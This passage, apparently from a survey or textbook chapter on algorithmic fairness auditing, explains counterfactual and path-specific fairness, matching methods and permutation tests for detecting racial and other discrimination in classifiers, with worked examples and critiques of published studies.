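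In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) object to design rules that withhold race from a model or limit race's indirect effects. In their example of college admissions, several popular definitions of fairness lead to a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than the college could have admitted by choosing a policy for its results. Their argument is about how to design a decision rule, so an auditor can still measure how race affects decisions without holding that the ideal effect is zero.

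### Letting some effects follow and not others

Path-specific fairness lies between the two tests. The auditor decides which routes from race to the decision are unfair, lets the effects of race follow along those routes, and blocks the rest. In the linear example, suppose that 8 of the 20 score points come from race's effect on income, and the other 12 come directly from race. The model uses only the score. An auditor who accepts differences due to income holds income fixed, so the score falls by 12 points and the prediction by 6 percentage points. The effect on the prediction would be zero if she also held the score fixed, and 10 percentage points if she held nothing fixed.

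The calculation goes through the graph one arrow at a time, passing the changed race along unfair arrows and the actual race along fair ones. In the example, this gives the score the applicant would have had if her race had been different but her income had not. Statisticians call this a nested counterfactual. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) gives a general rule for building one, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) sets out another version. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that if every path counts as unfair, the result is ordinary counterfactual fairness. If only the direct arrow from race to the decision counts as unfair, the result is the all-else-equal contrast.

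The choice of paths matters in the Berkeley admissions case. In the supplement to their paper, Kusner and colleagues consider a model in which women apply to more competitive courses and sex has no other effect on admission. An analyst who regards the choice of course as the applicant's own will find the lower admission rate for women acceptable, and will hold the course fixed while testing for a direct effect of sex. If the analyst thinks that earlier discrimination shaped the choice, the course should be allowed to change with sex.

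Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023), in *Simulating counterfactuals*, propose holding fixed the non-sensitive variables that directly affect the real outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, and letting the others change. In a recruitment decision, changing an applicant's gender may change her first name but not her education, because education affects how well she would do the job. A model that penalised women's names would fail this test even if it had no field for gender. They too call their condition counterfactual fairness.

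*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) requires the institution to declare before deployment which paths it considers acceptable, so that it cannot choose them after a complaint. The auditor then computes the share of people whose decision changes when the sensitive attribute changes along forbidden paths only. The paper tests this measure on 10,000 simulated credit applicants, with gender as the sensitive attribute. When gender affected only credit score and debt relative to income, both declared acceptable, the share was zero. Unrestricted counterfactual fairness gave 0.06 for the same data, just above the paper's compliance limit of 0.05. When direct discrimination was added, the share rose to 0.43.

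Such a declaration can excuse a lot of discrimination, because an institution that accepts credit score as a path also accepts any discrimination that went into the score. Two experts who labelled the paths for Kareem and Çeliktaş agreed somewhat less on which paths were acceptable (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on which paths existed (0.81).

### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity, or equal approval rates for each race, needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness, a more elaborate condition, adds almost nothing to it. They offered one theorem going from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity and another going the other way.

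One theorem states that counterfactual fairness implies parity. If predictions depend only on background factors, and those factors have the same distribution in every racial group, then the predictions do too. To prove the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies parity and define the background factor as its output. Changing a person's race does not change her background factors, so the output stays the same and the predictor is counterfactually fair.

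Silva accepts the first theorem only for a special case. The theorem fails if race is associated with something race does not cause. Suppose a bank's Black applicants are younger on average than its white applicants, and its model uses only age. Race does not cause age, so the model is counterfactually fair by the lemma, but approval rates differ between the groups.

He rejects the other theorem outright. His counterexample is a predictor that measures how far each person is above or below her own group's average. Similarly, a bank could guarantee parity by approving the top half of each racial group by credit score. If everyone would keep the same rank under another race, the bank's rule is also counterfactually fair. But if a person's rank among white applicants would be unrelated to her rank among Black applicants, half of the Black applicants it approves would have been refused if they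 had been white. The data look identical in both cases because they include each person's score under only one race.

Silva argues that the mistake is to treat a mathematical construct as a real cause. Race can still affect a model's output even if that output is called a background factor. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor can satisfy parity and still fail counterfactual fairness if the causal model is specified in advance. Their theorem lets them build a causal model to suit the predictor, but an auditor cannot do this, because her causal model has to describe how the applicants came to have their scores, whichever predictor the bank uses. Silva is therefore right that the two conditions differ for an audit.

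Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law-school experiment. As expected from their theorem, the Level 2 predictions showed no detectable difference between groups defined by race and sex, but the Level 3 predictions differed clearly. The unexplained parts of students' grades and LSAT scores, which Level 3 treats as background factors, still differed between the groups. Silva sees this as a problem with the Level 3 causal model, which may be wrong, and not as evidence about the definition.

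Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, found a version of the equivalence that does hold. They assume that an unobserved trait V, such as a student's ability, is unrelated to the sensitive attribute and that the analyst can recover it exactly from the recorded data. They also redraw chance influences, such as a distracting neighbour who spoils a student's homework, when they compute the counterfactual. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity conditional on V:

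(Ŷ | V = v, S = s) has the same distribution as (Ŷ | V = v, S = s′)

for every v and every pair of groups s and s′. This is stronger than ordinary parity. A school could admit half of its male and half of its female applicants, but choose the ablest men and the least able women. It would satisfy parity overall and violate it at every level of ability.

The condition resembles a comparison within sub-groups, but the members of each sub-group share an unrecorded trait, V. In the linear example, it would group a Black applicant who scores 680 with white applicants who score 700. This requires knowing how to derive V from the recorded data, which Generali Lince and colleagues take as given. Matching on the recorded covariates avoids that assumption. In credit, for example, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) uses people matched on financial features as stand-ins for counterfactuals, without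 claiming that they are valid counterfactuals.

### When the causal graph is uncertain

An auditor who changes race alone needs to know the classifier's inputs. To let the effects of race follow, she also needs to know what race affects and by how much. In the linear example, someone has to supply the 20 points. Kusner and colleagues concede that the data cannot determine this, because infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even if the data come from experiments on every variable. They describe such models as conjectures that are open to revision.

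The arrows in a causal graph can be as uncertain as the equations. With 10 variables, there are about 4.2 × 10^18 possible causal graphs without loops. Experts can rule out many of them, though *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that experts may disagree. Researchers also use causal discovery algorithms, which search for graphs that fit the associations in the data. Several graphs often fit equally well, because an association between two variables does not by itself show which one affects the other.

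The choice of algorithm can greatly affect the resulting graph. *Causal Humility* (2026) applies three algorithms to the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, and obtains three different graphs. One has no directed path from race to salary. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that race has no effect on salary, but the paper cautions that a path missing from a learned graph is not evidence that the social mechanism does not exist. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compares the graphs produced by four algorithms with a benchmark graph for heart-failure data. The algorithms recovered between 6 and 10 of the benchmark's 27 links between variables.

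Errors in the graph carry over into the audit. When Kareem and Çeliktaş removed their graph's direct arrow from gender to the decision, the measured harm fell from 0.430 to 0.012, well below their compliance limit. The discrimination was still in the data, but the graph no longer contained a forbidden path along which to measure it. Adding an incorrect arrow raised the measured harm only slightly, to 0.445. Leaving out a true path therefore looks like the more dangerous mistake, at least in this simulation.

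Valério and colleagues deal with the problem by auditing a classifier under many causal graphs. They resample the data, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, list every graph compatible with the output, and report how much the audit's result varies across graphs. On one simulated dataset, they first required only that the sensitive attribute come before the two covariates. Changing the attribute from 0 to 1 then reversed about 58% of a logistic regression's negative predictions. When they also ruled out an arrow from the attribute to one of the covariates, the figure fell to 0.4%, with the same classifier and data. On the Adult data, they found no clear sign of bias against women until they required sex and other basic characteristics to come before education and occupation. They then found bias with high confidence.

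Karvanen and colleagues suggest testing a classifier under several reasonable causal models and treating a failure under any of them as a sign that it is not fair in general. This cautious rule suits a bank that wants to avoid unfairness, but it is less suitable for proving discrimination, since the causal model under which the classifier fails may be wrong. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reduces what the analyst must know by grouping variables into clusters and using a partly known graph of the clusters. Its method is designed for fairness under interventions, which is a condition on averages. Kusner and colleagues warn that an average effect of zero can conceal strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half.

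Another difficulty is that the method of Valério and his co-authors assumes there are no hidden common causes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) allows for them in an analysis of COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. It uses partial identification, which estimates the range of counterfactual effects consistent with the data instead of a single figure.

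## Forming sub-groups with matching covariates

An auditor can match people on recorded covariates without a causal graph, but she needs people of both races at each covariate profile. She can sort everyone into sub-groups if there are only one or two covariates, but when there are dozens, few people have an exact match of the other race, so she has to decide which differences to tolerate and whom to leave out.

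### The stratified estimate

Suppose a bank's classifier has decided applications from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people, and the auditor divides the applicants into a strong group and a weak group.

| Applicants | White | White approved | Black | Black approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 90% | 200 | 85% | 5 points |
| Weak | 200 | 50% | 800 | 45% | 5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 82% | 1,000 | 53% | 29 points |

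The raw gap is 29 percentage points, but the gap within each sub-group is 5. The average gap across the two sub-groups, each with 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants, is therefore also 5 points. The other 24 points arise because 80% of the white applicants are strong, compared with 20% of the Black applicants.

The average gap within sub-groups equals the second-stage effect of race if ignorability and overlap both hold. Gaebler and colleagues write this result as

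second-stage effect = Σₓ (E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1]) × Pr(X = x | M = 1)

Y is the decision, Z is the recorded race, X is the set of covariates, and M = 1 restricts the analysis to files that reached the decision-maker. The proof first splits the average effect by covariate profile. Within each profile, ignorability implies that the average of Y(b) over everyone equals its average over the people recorded as Black, for whom Y(b) is the decision the auditor observed. The same reasoning applies to Y(w) and the people recorded as white. Overlap ensures that each profile contains people of both races to average over.

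To estimate the effect from data, the auditor replaces each term with its sample version. Let n be the number of people and nₓ the number in sub-group x, of whom n_bx are Black and n_wx are white, with approval rates p_bx and p_wx. The stratified difference in means and its standard error are

estimate = Σₓ (nₓ/n)(p_bx − p_wx)

standard error = √( Σₓ (nₓ/n)² [ p_bx(1 − p_bx)/n_bx + p_wx(1 − p_wx)/n_wx ] )

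In the example, the estimate is 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−5) = −5 points. Its standard error is 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about −9.7 to −0.3. The 200 weak white applicants are a tenth of the sample but account for more than half of the estimate's variance, because the estimate for half of all applicants depends on them.

If the sub-groups matched on every input of a fixed classifier, each approval rate would be 0% or 100%, and the standard error would be zero. If the rates are instead 85% and 90%, the "strong" applicants still differ in some input, unless the classifier has a random component. The 5-point gap is an effect of race only if those differences are unrelated to race.

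The weights matter when the gap varies between sub-groups, because each set of weights gives the correct average for a different set of people. Suppose the gap were 2 points among strong applicants and 8 among weak ones. The average would still be 5 points over all applicants, but 6.8 over the Black applicants, most of whom are weak, and 3.2 over the white applicants.

Gaebler and colleagues note that researchers often approximate the stratified estimate with a regression. A regression produces an estimate even if some sub-groups contain only one race, but it does so by extrapolating from the other sub-groups.

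### Exact and near matches

Exact matching is the strictest way to form sub-groups. The auditor groups people who have the same value on every covariate she has chosen, keeps the groups that contain both races, and discards the rest. Matching becomes harder as the number of possible combinations grows. Ten yes-or-no covariates allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Including income recorded to the dollar can leave almost everyone without a match.

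In coarsened exact matching, the auditor sorts each covariate into bins, such as incomes from $40,000 to $60,000. She can set the boundaries from her knowledge of the subject or let an algorithm choose them. She then puts people in the same sub-group if they share a bin on every covariate, and discards sub-groups that contain only one race. Any later regression uses the original values of the covariates. Two people in the same sub-group differ on each covariate by at most the width of the bin.

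Income differences within a bin can still be too large. Suppose that in the $40,000 to $60,000 bin most Black applicants earn about $46,000 and most white applicants about $54,000, and that a model which ignores race approves anyone earning over $50,000. The auditor will find a large racial gap in approvals within the bin. Collecting more applicants will not help, because the two groups will still have different incomes. *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching* (2026) makes the general criticism that imbalance inside a bin persists at any sample size. Narrower bins reduce the imbalance but leave more people unmatched.

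In nearest-neighbour matching, the auditor chooses a measure of distance and pairs each Black applicant with the closest white applicant, or the closest few, instead of sorting applicants into bins. If she matches with replacement, she can use the same white applicant several times, which gives closer matches but draws on fewer people. She discards the white applicants she did not select. Stuart's review of the field, *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), counts this as a drawback because some of them would have been reasonable comparators. Even the closest available white applicant may be very different from the Black applicant.

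To combine dollars, years and credit points into one distance, the auditor needs a common scale. The Mahalanobis distance measures each difference relative to how much the covariate varies, and allows for correlation between covariates:

d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x′)

Here x and x′ are the covariates of two people, and S is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each covariate and the covariance of each pair. If the covariates are uncorrelated, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences, with each difference measured in standard deviations of that covariate.

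Two people can have a small total distance between them but still differ greatly on one covariate. For example, a Black applicant might have two possible white matches. The first has the same income but differs by a full standard deviation in debt, so the squared distance is 1. The second differs by 0.8 standard deviations in both, so the squared distance is 1.28. The auditor would choose the first, which is the worse match if the model depends mainly on debt. *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (2024) explains that Mahalanobis matching alone does not control the imbalance on each covariate separately. An auditor can control it by setting a caliper, or maximum permitted difference, for each covariate and discarding anyone who has no match within all of them.

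More data also helps less as the number of covariates grows. The typical squared distance from a person to the nearest of n candidates shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/d), where d is the number of continuous covariates. The same rate appears in the bounds on imbalance in *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (2026). Making the pool of candidates 100 times as large cuts the squared distance by 99% with 2 covariates, but by only 37% with 20.

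### Propensity scores and full matching

Propensity-score matching avoids this problem by reducing all the covariates to one number. In a race audit, the propensity score of a covariate profile is the share of people with that profile who are Black:

e(x) = Pr(Z = b | X = x)

The auditor estimates the propensity score by training a model, often a logistic regression, to predict race from the covariates. She then pairs Black and white applicants with similar scores. If she also sets a caliper, which is the largest difference in scores allowed within a pair, she discards anyone who has no match within it.

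Among people with the same true score, the covariates have the same distribution in both racial groups, but two people matched on the score can still have different covariates. An applicant with a high income and a short credit history may have the same score as one with a low income and a long history, and a classifier could treat the two very differently without using race. The average difference over many such pairs can be a good estimate of the effect of race, even though the difference within any one pair may have nothing to do with race. Some researchers therefore use the score to list the candidates within the caliper, then choose the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.

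Full matching puts everyone into a sub-group that contains at least one person of each race. One sub-group might have a single Black applicant and six white ones, and another might have the reverse. An algorithm chooses the number of sub-groups and their members so that people in the same sub-group are as close as possible overall, usually on the propensity score. Weights then correct for the unequal numbers of each race. The auditor need not discard anyone and can average over all applicants or over one racial group. But if an applicant has no close counterpart, full matching without a caliper matches that applicant to a distant one.

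### Who is left after matching

The auditor can check overlap by looking for profiles that include applicants of only one race. Suppose the bank in the example also had 500 Black applicants with no credit history, and no white applicants like them. If the classifier refused all 500, the auditor could not tell from the records whether it would also have refused white applicants with no history. The auditor can drop the 500 and still report a valid gap of 5 points, but that figure leaves out a third of the bank's Black applicants. Gaebler and colleagues warn that the effect in the original population may differ, sometimes substantially, from the effect among those who remain.

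After matching, the auditor checks balance, which means whether the covariates have similar distributions in the two racial groups. A common measure is the standardised difference, the difference between the groups' means divided by a standard deviation. If it is too large, she changes the matching procedure and tries again. She can do this before she looks at any decisions, so that they do not influence her choice of matches.

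Good balance between the races is not enough if the matched people no longer resemble the original population. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with COMPAS scores from Broward County in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*. Their unmatched data contained 8,732 records of Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, scores of 5 or more were 22 percentage points more common for Black defendants than for white ones. They then drew 1,000 pairs, each with one Black and one white defendant of the same sex and age, with the same number of prior convictions and the same charge. In these pairs the gap was 8 percentage points.

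Defendants with long records rarely have an exact match, so the matched pairs don't show that differences in age, record and charge explain most of the original gap. The share of defendants with more than one prior fell from 51% in the full data to 20% in the matched pairs, and the share under 25 rose from 21% to 38%. When the researchers matched on broad categories of age and priors, the share with more than one prior was 75% and the gap was 12.5 points. They advise against using either matched set.

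Their results for defendants charged with battery are more credible. They divided these defendants into 18 sub-groups by sex, age band and number of priors, and randomly deleted records from whichever race had more in each. This left 1,052 of 1,366 records, with a mix of ages and priors close to the original. The gap fell by about a third, from 16 to 11 points. Even here, Honenberger and colleagues cannot say how far matching removed a distortion and how far it introduced one. The four covariates also do not cover everything that could affect a COMPAS score.

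### Sex and earnings, race and arrest

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of covariates. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared five methods on the same data. They start from two definitions of fairness for a sensitive attribute A with values a and a′, where a marks the protected group:

FACE, "fair on average causal effect": E[Y(a) − Y(a′)] = 0

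FACT, "fair on average causal effect on the treated": E[Y(a) − Y(a′) | A = a] = 0

FACE concerns the average effect over the whole population, while FACT concerns the average effect over members of the protected group. In the version of the bank example where the gap is 2 points for strong applicants and 8 for weak ones, the FACE average is 5 points and the FACT average is 6.8.

To estimate the population-wide effect, Khademi and colleagues give each person a weight equal to her group's share of the whole population divided by its share of the people with her covariates. In the bank example, half of all applicants are Black, but only 20% of strong applicants are. Each strong Black applicant therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each weak one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The 200 strong and 800 weak Black applicants now count as 500 each, as do the strong and weak white applicants. The weighted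 approval rates are 65% and 70%, so the gap is 5 points, the same as the stratified gap. The researchers then regress the outcome on the sensitive attribute and the covariates, using these weights. To estimate the effect on the protected group, they first match people and then run a similar regression on the matched sample.

One dataset was Adult, which has US census records for 46,033 people and 45 features. The sensitive attribute was sex, and the outcome was earning more than $50,000 a year. The other dataset came from New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2014, and its outcome was arrest after a stop. It had 73 features and 7,593 records of men whom police had listed as Black-Hispanic or white. The results concern pay and policing, because neither outcome is a classifier's decision.

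Exact matching found no matches in either dataset. The researchers ran the other four methods on propensity scores, and when they used a caliper, they set it to a quarter of a standard deviation. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For earnings, a ratio below 1 means that women had lower odds of high earnings than men. For arrests, a ratio above 1 means that Black-Hispanic men had higher odds of arrest than white men.

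| Method | Women / men matched | Odds ratio, high earnings | Black-Hispanic / white men matched | Odds ratio, arrest | p-value, arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting (population-wide) | – | 0.34 | – | 1.31 | 0.030 |
| Nearest neighbour | 13,330 / 4,922 | 0.53 | 2,605 / 1,305 | 1.05 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbour with caliper | 13,301 / 5,258 | 0.52 | 2,605 / 1,414 | 1.28 | 0.124 |
| Mahalanobis within caliper | 13,301 / 5,838 | 0.56 | 2,605 / 1,264 | 1.38 | 0.078 |
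| Full matching | 13,330 / 15,320 | 0.56 | 2,605 / 4,958 | 1.17 | 0.364 |

On the Adult data, every method gives a statistically significant estimate that women had lower odds of high earnings than comparable men. On the stop-and-frisk data, the population-wide estimate shows a racial gap, but none of the matched estimates is significant. Khademi and colleagues take this as a lack of evidence for racial bias on average. They suggest the two results differ partly because the first averages over everyone and the second only over Black-Hispanic men.

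A simpler explanation is that the matched estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for full matching runs from about 0.84 to 1.63. The intervals for all four methods include both 1 and the population-wide figure of 1.31, and the Mahalanobis estimate is above 1.31. The stop-and-frisk results therefore give little reason to think that the gap disappears among matched men.

The researchers also tested their methods on 1,000 simulated cases with no discrimination, and correctly got estimates of almost exactly zero. This was an easy test because the simulated outcome was an exact linear function of the covariates, so the final regression would have returned zero no matter how poor the matches were.

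The Adult results have a different weakness. The dataset has a "relationship" column with values including "husband" and "wife". Nearly all the husbands are men and nearly all the wives are women, so the column encodes sex for many married people even after the sex column is removed. Khademi and colleagues report excluding only the sex column. Their count of 45 features also suggests that they kept "relationship", because it equals the six numerical columns plus one column for each category of employer, marital status, occupation, relationship and race.

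If they did keep it, a wife could almost never match a man exactly, and a model predicting sex from the other columns would separate most husbands from all the women. The reported figures fit this. Before matching, the average scores of women and men were 3.35 standard deviations apart. Even full matching covered only 28,650 of the 46,033 people, because the researchers first dropped those whose scores fell outside the range the two groups shared. The people dropped probably included many husbands. If so, the matched estimates are of little use for comparing married women's pay with married men's.

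An auditor of a classifier that used this column would have no good option, because matching on it destroys overlap and leaving it out ignores one of the classifier's inputs. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* does not match on marital status in the Adult data because it may be a proxy for sex.

### Comparators for one complaint

The estimates so far are averages, but a person who complains of discrimination wants to know about her own case. In situation testing, the auditor compares a control group, the k people most similar to the complainant from her own racial group, with a test group, the k most similar people from the other. If a bank refused 7 of 10 similar Black applicants and only 2 of 10 similar white applicants, a Black applicant's complaint has some support. The auditor has to choose k, the measure of distance, and how strong the evidence must be. A small k keeps the comparators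 similar to the complainant, but makes it harder to tell discrimination from chance.

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), the auditor uses a structural causal model to estimate what the complainant's covariates would have been if her race had been different. The auditor then forms the test group from people of the other race who resemble this counterfactual version of the complainant, rather than the complainant as she is. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) extends the method from one sensitive attribute to several.

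In the earlier linear example, ordinary situation testing compares a Black complainant who scores 680 with white applicants who also score about 680. The counterfactual version compares her with white applicants who score about 700. If the bank refuses everyone below 690, only the counterfactual version supports her complaint.

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2024) also build a comparison group for each case in *Peer-induced Fairness*, with firm size as the sensitive attribute. They took 1,719 micro-firms (fewer than 10 employees and an annual turnover below £2 million) and 2,440 larger firms from a survey of small and medium-sized UK businesses. They trained a logistic regression on 15 features to predict whether a bank would approve a loan. They then compared each micro-firm's predicted chance of approval with the average for its larger "peers", excluding micro-firms with fewer than about 35 peers.

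They report that 41.51% of the micro-firms were disadvantaged relative to their peers, 56.40% were advantaged, and 2.48% were treated fairly (the published shares add up to slightly more than 100%). Banks had refused 52.42% of the most disadvantaged micro-firms, compared with 9.97% of their peers.

These figures do not show that size alone changed the predictions, because firms matched as peers can have quite different features. For each firm, the researchers take the probability that a firm with its features belongs to its size class, and divide it by that class's overall share of the sample. Two firms are peers if these ratios are close, which means they are about equally typical of their own size class. Micro-firms are 41% of the sample, so a micro-firm whose features imply a 60% chance of being one has a ratio of 1.45. A larger firm with the same ratio has features that imply only a 15%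 chance of being a micro-firm. Propensity-score matching would have required about 60% for both.

The share of fair treatment is also very low partly because of how the test works. Fang and colleagues repeatedly draw 30 peers, average their predicted chances, and test whether the mean of 100 such averages equals the micro-firm's own chance. With that many draws, even a small difference is statistically significant, and few firms of any size would have a predicted chance exactly equal to the average of a varied group.

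### Matched pairs as a measure of a model

In *Counterpart Fairness* (2023), Wang, Zhou and colleagues use matched pairs to score a classifier as a whole. They first train a separate model to predict race and use its propensity scores to find candidate matches from the other group. They then choose among the candidates using a version of the Mahalanobis distance with weights learned from the data. Each person in the smaller group gets at most one counterpart, and those without a close one are excluded. The score is the absolute difference between the classifier's average predictions for the two sides of the matched pairs.

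They first examined overlap in four datasets and dropped two, Adult and German Credit, because the groups' propensity scores were clearly separate. They trained a random forest on each of the other two, COMPAS and MIMIC (a collection of intensive-care records), and compared its predictions for Black and white people.

| Dataset and prediction | Difference, everyone | Difference, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
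| COMPAS, reoffending | 0.275 | 0.442 |
| MIMIC, ventilation of sepsis patients | 0.035 | 0.058 |

In both cases the gap grew after matching. Wang and colleagues conclude that measures based on everyone can dilute strong signs of bias against similar people. The COMPAS result is surprising, since Honenberger and colleagues found a smaller gap after matching records from the same county. However, Wang and colleagues compared their own model's predictions, while Honenberger and colleagues compared the actual COMPAS scores of defendants who did not reoffend. The studies also matched on different covariates and kept different people.

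The counterparts may not be very close. If two people have nearly the same inputs, a large difference in their predictions must come from race, if the model receives it, or from small remaining differences to which the model is very sensitive. Wang and colleagues learn their distance measure by minimising the total distance between matched people, and a measure can do this by giving little weight to the covariates on which those people differ most. They check balance with significance tests and find significant differences between the groups before matching but not after. Khademi and colleagues avoid such tests as misleading. A smaller sample produces larger p-values even if the difference between the groups has not changed.

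*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* matches each applicant with the person in the other group who has the same outcome label and the closest financial features. An optional limit on distance excludes poor matches. The paper then compares the reasons behind the pair's two predictions by using a standard technique for estimating how much each input contributed to each prediction. The score measures how far the two sets of contributions differ.

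The paper applies this to US mortgage records from 2024, comparing white and non-white applicants. With an ordinary neural network, 51% of applicants had the same prediction as their match but a substantially different explanation. Five methods for making outcomes fairer left this share between 50% and 53%. Training a network with a penalty for inconsistent explanations reduced the share to 1%. The average difference in explanations fell from 0.36 to 0.16 according to the results table, although the text gives the final figure as 0.26.

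Some of these differences in explanation would remain even if the model ignored race, because the two people in a pair match only approximately on the financial features and may differ freely on the rest. Matching on the label can also hide discrimination. Suppose the label is a past lending decision, and the lender required higher incomes from Black applicants. Black applicants refused because of this rule would never be paired with approved white applicants of similar income, because their labels differ, even though that comparison would reveal the rule.

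## Shuffling race within sub-groups as a statistical test

A gap between matched applicants can arise by chance, because people in the same sub-group usually still differ in something the auditor did not match on, and the better-placed ones may happen to be white. A randomisation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one.

Take the bank with 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, where the approval rate for Black applicants was 5 percentage points lower in both the strong and the weak sub-group. The auditor proceeds as follows:

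1. Compute the average gap across the sub-groups, which is −5 points.
2. Reshuffle the race labels within each sub-group, keeping the number of each race the same. In the strong sub-group, a random 200 of the 1,000 applicants now count as Black. Everyone keeps the same decision and covariates.
3. Recompute the average gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Find the share of shuffled gaps that are at least as far from zero as the observed gap.

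This share is the p-value. In the example, the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and about 4% of them reach 5 points in one direction or the other, so the p-value is about 0.04. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, also count the actual arrangement as one of the possibilities:

p = (1 + K) / (1 + M)

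where M is the number of shuffles and K is the number with a gap at least as extreme as the observed one. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

### The null hypothesis and the imagined lottery

The null hypothesis is that no one's decision depends on race, so Y(b) = Y(w) for every applicant. Statisticians call this a sharp null because it determines every missing potential outcome. If it is true, a white applicant whom the bank approved would also have been approved if they were Black. Each shuffled dataset is then what the auditor would have observed if race had been assigned that way.

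The test also assumes that everyone in a sub-group had the same chance of carrying each label, which makes all arrangements with the same racial counts equally likely. In a real experiment, this is true because the experimenter assigns the labels at random, but here the shuffle only imitates an experiment that nobody ran. Pimentel and Huang (2022), in *Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs*, compare a matched set to a small randomised trial, provided that its members have exactly the same propensity score. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis and the assumption taken together, and the auditor can attribute the result to race only if she has good reason to trust the assumption.

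The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this procedure a local permutation test. Shuffling race across all the bank's applicants would test a different hypothesis. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reassigns group labels across everyone, keeping only the group sizes fixed, to test whether a model's errors are related to group membership at all. That shuffle would give a tiny p-value for the bank's approvals even if the gap within each sub-group were zero, because far more of the white applicants are strong.

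The test is useful when matches are approximate, when inputs are missing, or when the decisions are partly random or come from people. An auditor who can match people exactly on every input of a fixed classifier except race does not need it, because a single pair with different decisions proves that the classifier uses race. Shuffling the race labels within that pair would give a p-value of 1, because both arrangements have a gap of the same size.

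### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

With matched pairs, each shuffle amounts to tossing a coin for every pair and swapping the two race labels if it lands heads. Suppose the auditor has 200 pairs. In 30, the classifier approved only the white applicant, in 14 it approved only the Black applicant, and in the other 156 it made the same decision for both. The gap in approval rates is (30 − 14)/200, or 8 percentage points.

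The 156 pairs contribute nothing to the gap whichever way their coins land. In each of the other 44, a swap turns a white-only approval into a Black-only approval or the reverse. Under the null hypothesis, the number of white-only approvals therefore behaves like the number of heads in 44 fair tosses, and the auditor can calculate the p-value without running any shuffles:

p = 2 × Σₖ₌₃₀⁴⁴ C(44, k) / 2⁴⁴ = 0.0226

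C(44, k) is the number of ways to get k heads, and the factor of 2 allows for an equally large gap in the other direction. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A common approximation compares (|30 − 14| − 1)²/(30 + 14) = 5.11 with a chi-square distribution and gives a p-value of 0.024.

The design of an audit can make McNemar's test useless. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used language models to write résumés for 100 candidates for each of five jobs. They produced nine more versions of each résumé with different signals of sex, age, disability and other characteristics, and used McNemar's test to examine whether candidates moved into or out of the top 10. But they ranked the candidates in each version only against one another, so every candidate who left a job's top 10 was replaced by exactly one other.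 The reported rates imply that 4 to 8 candidates left the top 10 under each version and the same number entered. The test could not have found a difference even if one version had halved every candidate's score.

### Leftover differences in coarse sub-groups

Shuffling assumes that every member of a sub-group is equally likely to be white. This is a poor assumption when sub-groups are coarse, for example when the richer members of an income bin are more likely to be white. Shuffling spreads race evenly across incomes within the bin, so the shuffled gaps centre on zero while the real gap does not.

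Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that more data can make this worse. Suppose income differences within the bank's sub-groups create a spurious gap of 1 point. With 2,000 applicants, the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 1-point error seldom affects the result. With 200,000 applicants, the standard deviation is 0.23 points, and the test will almost always reject a true null hypothesis. The auditor needs narrower bins as her sample grows, but bins with very few people make a real gap harder to detect. Kim and colleagues ease this conflict by shuffling within narrow bins, which limits the leftover differences, and computing the test statistic over wider ones.

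Every method of this kind needs assumptions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) cites a 2020 theorem by Shah and Peters about continuous data. Under this theorem, a test that keeps its false-positive rate at 5% for every continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis holds has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real dependence. The auditor therefore needs a further assumption, for example that the chances of being Black and of being approved change smoothly with income, so that applicants with similar incomes are nearly interchangeable. Chen and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the test loses only a limited amount of power even with bins of two people.

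They pair people with similar covariates without looking at race, so many pairs contain two people of the same race and add nothing to the test. Ordinary matching, by contrast, uses race to form the pairs. Pimentel and Huang note that if the race labels had been different, the matching algorithm might have chosen different pairs, so some of the shuffled arrangements could never have occurred with the pairs the auditor has. In their simulations, this raised the false positive rate.

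### Modelling the chance of each label

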